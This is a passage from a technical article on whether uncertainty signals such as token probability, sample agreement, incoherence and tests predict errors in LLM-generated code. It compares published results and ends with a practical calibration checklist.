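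The predicted edits came from nine other programmers who had corrected the same programs. The tool highlighted a token if at least four of the six who worked on that program had changed it. The researchers chose the two thresholds so that both methods highlighted about the same amount of text, 205 and 203 characters.

| Result | No highlights | Token probability | Predicted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
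| Minutes per task | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting code by token probability had no measurable benefit over no highlighting. People worked significantly faster with highlights of predicted edits than with token-probability highlights, but their speed advantage over no highlights was only borderline significant. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

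Highlighting tokens based on their probability also hardly affected what people edited. People left 73.9% of the tokens selected by this method unchanged with highlighting, and 76.8% without it. For tokens that were predicted to be edited, highlighting lowered the unchanged share from 53.5% to 35.3%.

One program, for example, was supposed to convert a number to base 7, and its visible error was an extra "0" at the end of every result. The predicted edits marked only that "0", while token probability marked correct words such as `class`, `if`, `else` and `return`, where the model could have continued in several ways. But better highlights also carry a risk. Removing the "0" was enough to pass the tests, but the program still failed in one edge case, and three of the nine people who had the predicted edits for this task missed it.

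The predicted edits were an idealised aid, because they relied on fixes by six people, which a tool wouldn't have for a new program. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) tested methods that don't need these fixes. They had stronger models repair faulty programs written by GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with as few changes as possible, then checked how well each method predicted which lines the repair would change. The table shows AUROC, followed by the Brier skill score after Platt scaling.

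| Method | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the line | 0.61 / 0.03 | 0.55 / 0.01 |
| Comparison with other samples | 0.72 / 0.13 | 0.72 / 0.13 |
| Asking a model about each line | 0.75 / 0.17 | 0.71 / 0.10 |
| Small trained probe | 0.76 / 0.19 | 0.82 / 0.31 |

The probe is a small classifier that uses the internal states of a 0.5-billion-parameter model as that model processes the finished code, so it also works on code from closed models. But it needs training on similar code. When it was trained only on other datasets and tested on functions from real GitHub projects, its skill was just 0.08 for GPT-4o and 0.04 for Qwen.

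Even the 0.61 for token probability may overstate how well it highlights wrong lines. That figure comes from comparing lines across all the programs, including fully correct ones, so a method can raise it by recognising easy tasks. A programmer needs to know which line of one particular program is wrong. When there is no training data, comparing samples is a better starting point. *R-U-SURE?* (2023) compared 31 completions and located edits better than its baselines.

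### Triggering another attempt

If a program gets a low score, the model could try again before anyone sees it. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* tested this with three small models on 31 HumanEval problems and 155 BigCodeBench tasks.

The trigger for a retry was uncertainty estimated by a probe of the model's hidden states, not token probability. The probe was trained to predict how much the behaviour of several sampled programs would differ. The researchers tried thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7 and chose the one that best balanced missed failures against false alarms, which was 0.5 for the Llama and DeepSeek models and 0.7 for Qwen. If the uncertainty was above the threshold, the model sampled new programs until one fell below it, up to a limit of five attempts. If none did, the least uncertain program became the answer. Under a second policy, the model retried until the tests passed, regardless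 of uncertainty, with the same limit.

| Benchmark | Model | One greedy program | Retry when uncertain | Retry until tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Llama-3.2-3B | 39% | 29% | 45% |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 81% | 77% | 87% |
| HumanEval | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 61% | 58% | 87% |
| BigCodeBench | Llama-3.2-3B | 27.1% | 23.9% | 36.8% |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 29.7% | 25.8% | 37.4% |
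| BigCodeBench | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 18.1% | 23.9% | 38.1% |

Retrying when the model was uncertain lowered the pass rate in five of the six cases and took 2.5 to 4.6 times as long as writing one program. The individual losses were small, with Llama solving three fewer HumanEval problems and the other two models one fewer each, so the fact that most cases got worse is better evidence than any single result.

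Retrying until the tests passed helped every time, but this was almost guaranteed. The policy appears to use the same tests that score the final program, so it never replaces a program that would have counted as correct. If those tests are incomplete, the true gain would be smaller.

Simple arithmetic explains how retries can do harm. If a share $a$ of the $n$ flagged programs already work and a new attempt works with probability $b$, replacing them changes the number of working programs by

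$$n(b - a)$$

Suppose the trigger flags 30 programs, 15 of which work, and the model replaces all 30. If new attempts succeed 40% of the time, only 12 will work afterwards. The trigger must therefore find programs that are less likely to work than their replacements, not just less likely to work than average. This is difficult because the flagged tasks tend to be hard, and new attempts at hard tasks often fail too. The new attempts also come from sampling, which can be less accurate than greedy decoding.

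A token-based trigger would probably have had the same problem. On HumanEval, mean token entropy correlated with correctness at −0.42, −0.23 and −0.22 for the three models, compared with −0.20, −0.48 and −0.42 for the probe. A method that reconsiders individual high-entropy tokens, also tested in the paper, lowered the pass rate in four of six cases.

Cheng and colleagues' system for answering questions about tables benefited slightly from a token-probability trigger, but the trigger made the model review its code instead of just sampling again. A safer design uses a low score only to start a check, and replaces the original program only if the new one does better on that check.

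### Stronger signals and what they cost

Measuring agreement between samples can show that the model would have written something different on another attempt, whereas token confidence can't because it comes from a single program.

*Showing LLM-Generated Code Selectively Based on Confidence of LLMs* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HonestCoder, an early system of this kind. HonestCoder samples 20 programs and averages their pairwise similarity in text, syntax, data flow and embeddings. If the average is below a threshold, it tells the user that it can't solve the task. Across four models and two languages, its AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.74, compared with 0.52 to 0.59 for the average token probability. The comparison favoured task-level signals such as HonestCoder's, because a task counted as solved if any of five programs passed. Li and colleagues report that the method adds only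 about 0.4 seconds, since the samples can run in parallel, but it still has to generate all 20 programs.

Similar code can behave differently, and different code can behave identically, so it is better to compare what the programs do. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, define a model's incoherence on a task as the probability that two of its programs give different outputs for a random input $X$:

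$$I = \Pr\bigl(\pi_1(X) \neq \pi_2(X)\bigr)$$

If only one output is right, at least one of two disagreeing programs must be wrong. Each program is wrong with probability $E$, so the chance that at least one is wrong can't exceed $2E$. Hence

$$I \leq 2E$$

If outputs differ 10% of the time, the model's error rate must be at least 5%.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models, using ten programs per task and 1,000 generated inputs. Incoherence flagged an average of 69% of the tasks with detectable error on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. It missed the rest because every sampled program gave the same outputs, including the wrong ones. MBPP tasks with zero incoherence still had an average error of 19%, compared with 30% overall.

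More programs catch more errors, with diminishing returns. These are the results for GPT-4o on all 426 MBPP tasks:

| Programs per task | Total cost | Erroneous tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.87 | 0% |
| 2 | $1.76 | 40% |
| 5 | $4.40 | 64% |
| 10 | $8.81 | 72% |
| 50 | $43.95 | 81% |

The paper's report of no false positives applies to tasks, not to individual programs. If nine programs agree and one differs, the model does sometimes fail on that task, but the user's program may be one of nine correct ones. The guarantee also doesn't hold for tasks with several acceptable outputs, such as "return any valid route". A better way to judge one program is to count how many of the others behave as it does, as with the functional equivalence rate described earlier.

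Asking the model whether its code is right takes only one short extra call, but *Functional Entropy* found that the method's usefulness varied widely. In Ribeiro and Devanbu's test, the probability of "True" identified the correct HumanEval program in only 7% to 27% of tasks, below the random baseline for all four models.

Running tests gives the most direct evidence of whether code is correct. Existing tests take almost no effort to run once there is a safe place to run the code. If no tests exist, the model can write some, though they may contain the same misunderstanding as the program.

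| Signal | What it needs | Extra generation | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | Logprobs | None | Confident mistakes |
| Asking the model | One more call | A few tokens | Varies by model and language |
| Similarity of samples | Several programs | Often 10 to 20 programs | Shared mistakes, different but equivalent code |
| Incoherence | Several programs, valid inputs, a sandbox | At least one more program | Shared mistakes |
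| Self-written tests | A sandbox | A set of tests | Misread tasks, forgotten edge cases |
| Existing tests | Tests and a sandbox | None | Anything the tests don't cover |

Extra programs are rarely too expensive to generate for short functions. Ten GPT-4o programs cost about two cents per MBPP task. If a review takes $10 of a programmer's time, the extra programs pay for themselves by safely avoiding one review in 500. Token confidence is most useful when the programs are long and therefore cost much more, when the code needs a database or a network connection to run, or when there may be no time for any of these checks, as in autocomplete.

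It is less clear whether token confidence adds anything once tests are available. In *Code Is More Than Text*, tests the models wrote themselves had an average AUROC of about 0.75 across the five models. Adding top-5 entropy and agreement between solution plans raised the average to 0.776. Entropy had a weight of only 0.2 in the combination, compared with 0.4 for each of the others, and the plans may account for most of the improvement. The paper reports only a weak correlation between entropy and test results (0.18), but this doesn't prove that entropy helps, since random noise would be uncorrelated with the tests too.

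A more useful experiment would test whether token confidence predicts which of the programs that pass the available tests are still wrong. Researchers could run it with HumanEval and its stricter version, HumanEval+. Until there is such evidence, a high score shouldn't exempt a program from tests that take little time or compute. When tests or reviewers are scarce, developers can use the score to choose which programs to check first.

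### A checklist

1. **Record.** Save the log probability of each written token at temperature 1, before any truncation. Save the token numbers as well, and mark missing values as missing.
2. **Clean.** Catch empty, truncated and endlessly repeating outputs with ordinary checks before scoring anything.
3. **Label.** Decide what counts as correct before looking at the scores. Run the tests on the reference solutions, and run them more than once to find flaky ones.
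4. **Combine.** Compute several formulas, including the geometric mean, the minimum and, where possible, top-5 entropy. Include program length as a baseline.
5. **Measure.** Calculate the AUROC with a margin of error. If the score will choose between programs for one task, measure it within tasks.
6. **Calibrate.** Fit the curve on some problems and check the Brier skill score on others. If the skill isn't clearly above zero, use the overall pass rate instead.
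7. **Set the threshold.** Work it out from the costs of a review and a failure, then confirm the pass rate of new programs above it.
8. **Compare.** Check whether tests or a few extra samples do better at an acceptable price, and whether the token score still adds anything to them.
9. **Monitor.** Review a random sample of the accepted programs, because their failures may otherwise go unnoticed. Compare their pass rate with the average estimate, and check the calibration again whenever the model, prompt, tasks or tests change.
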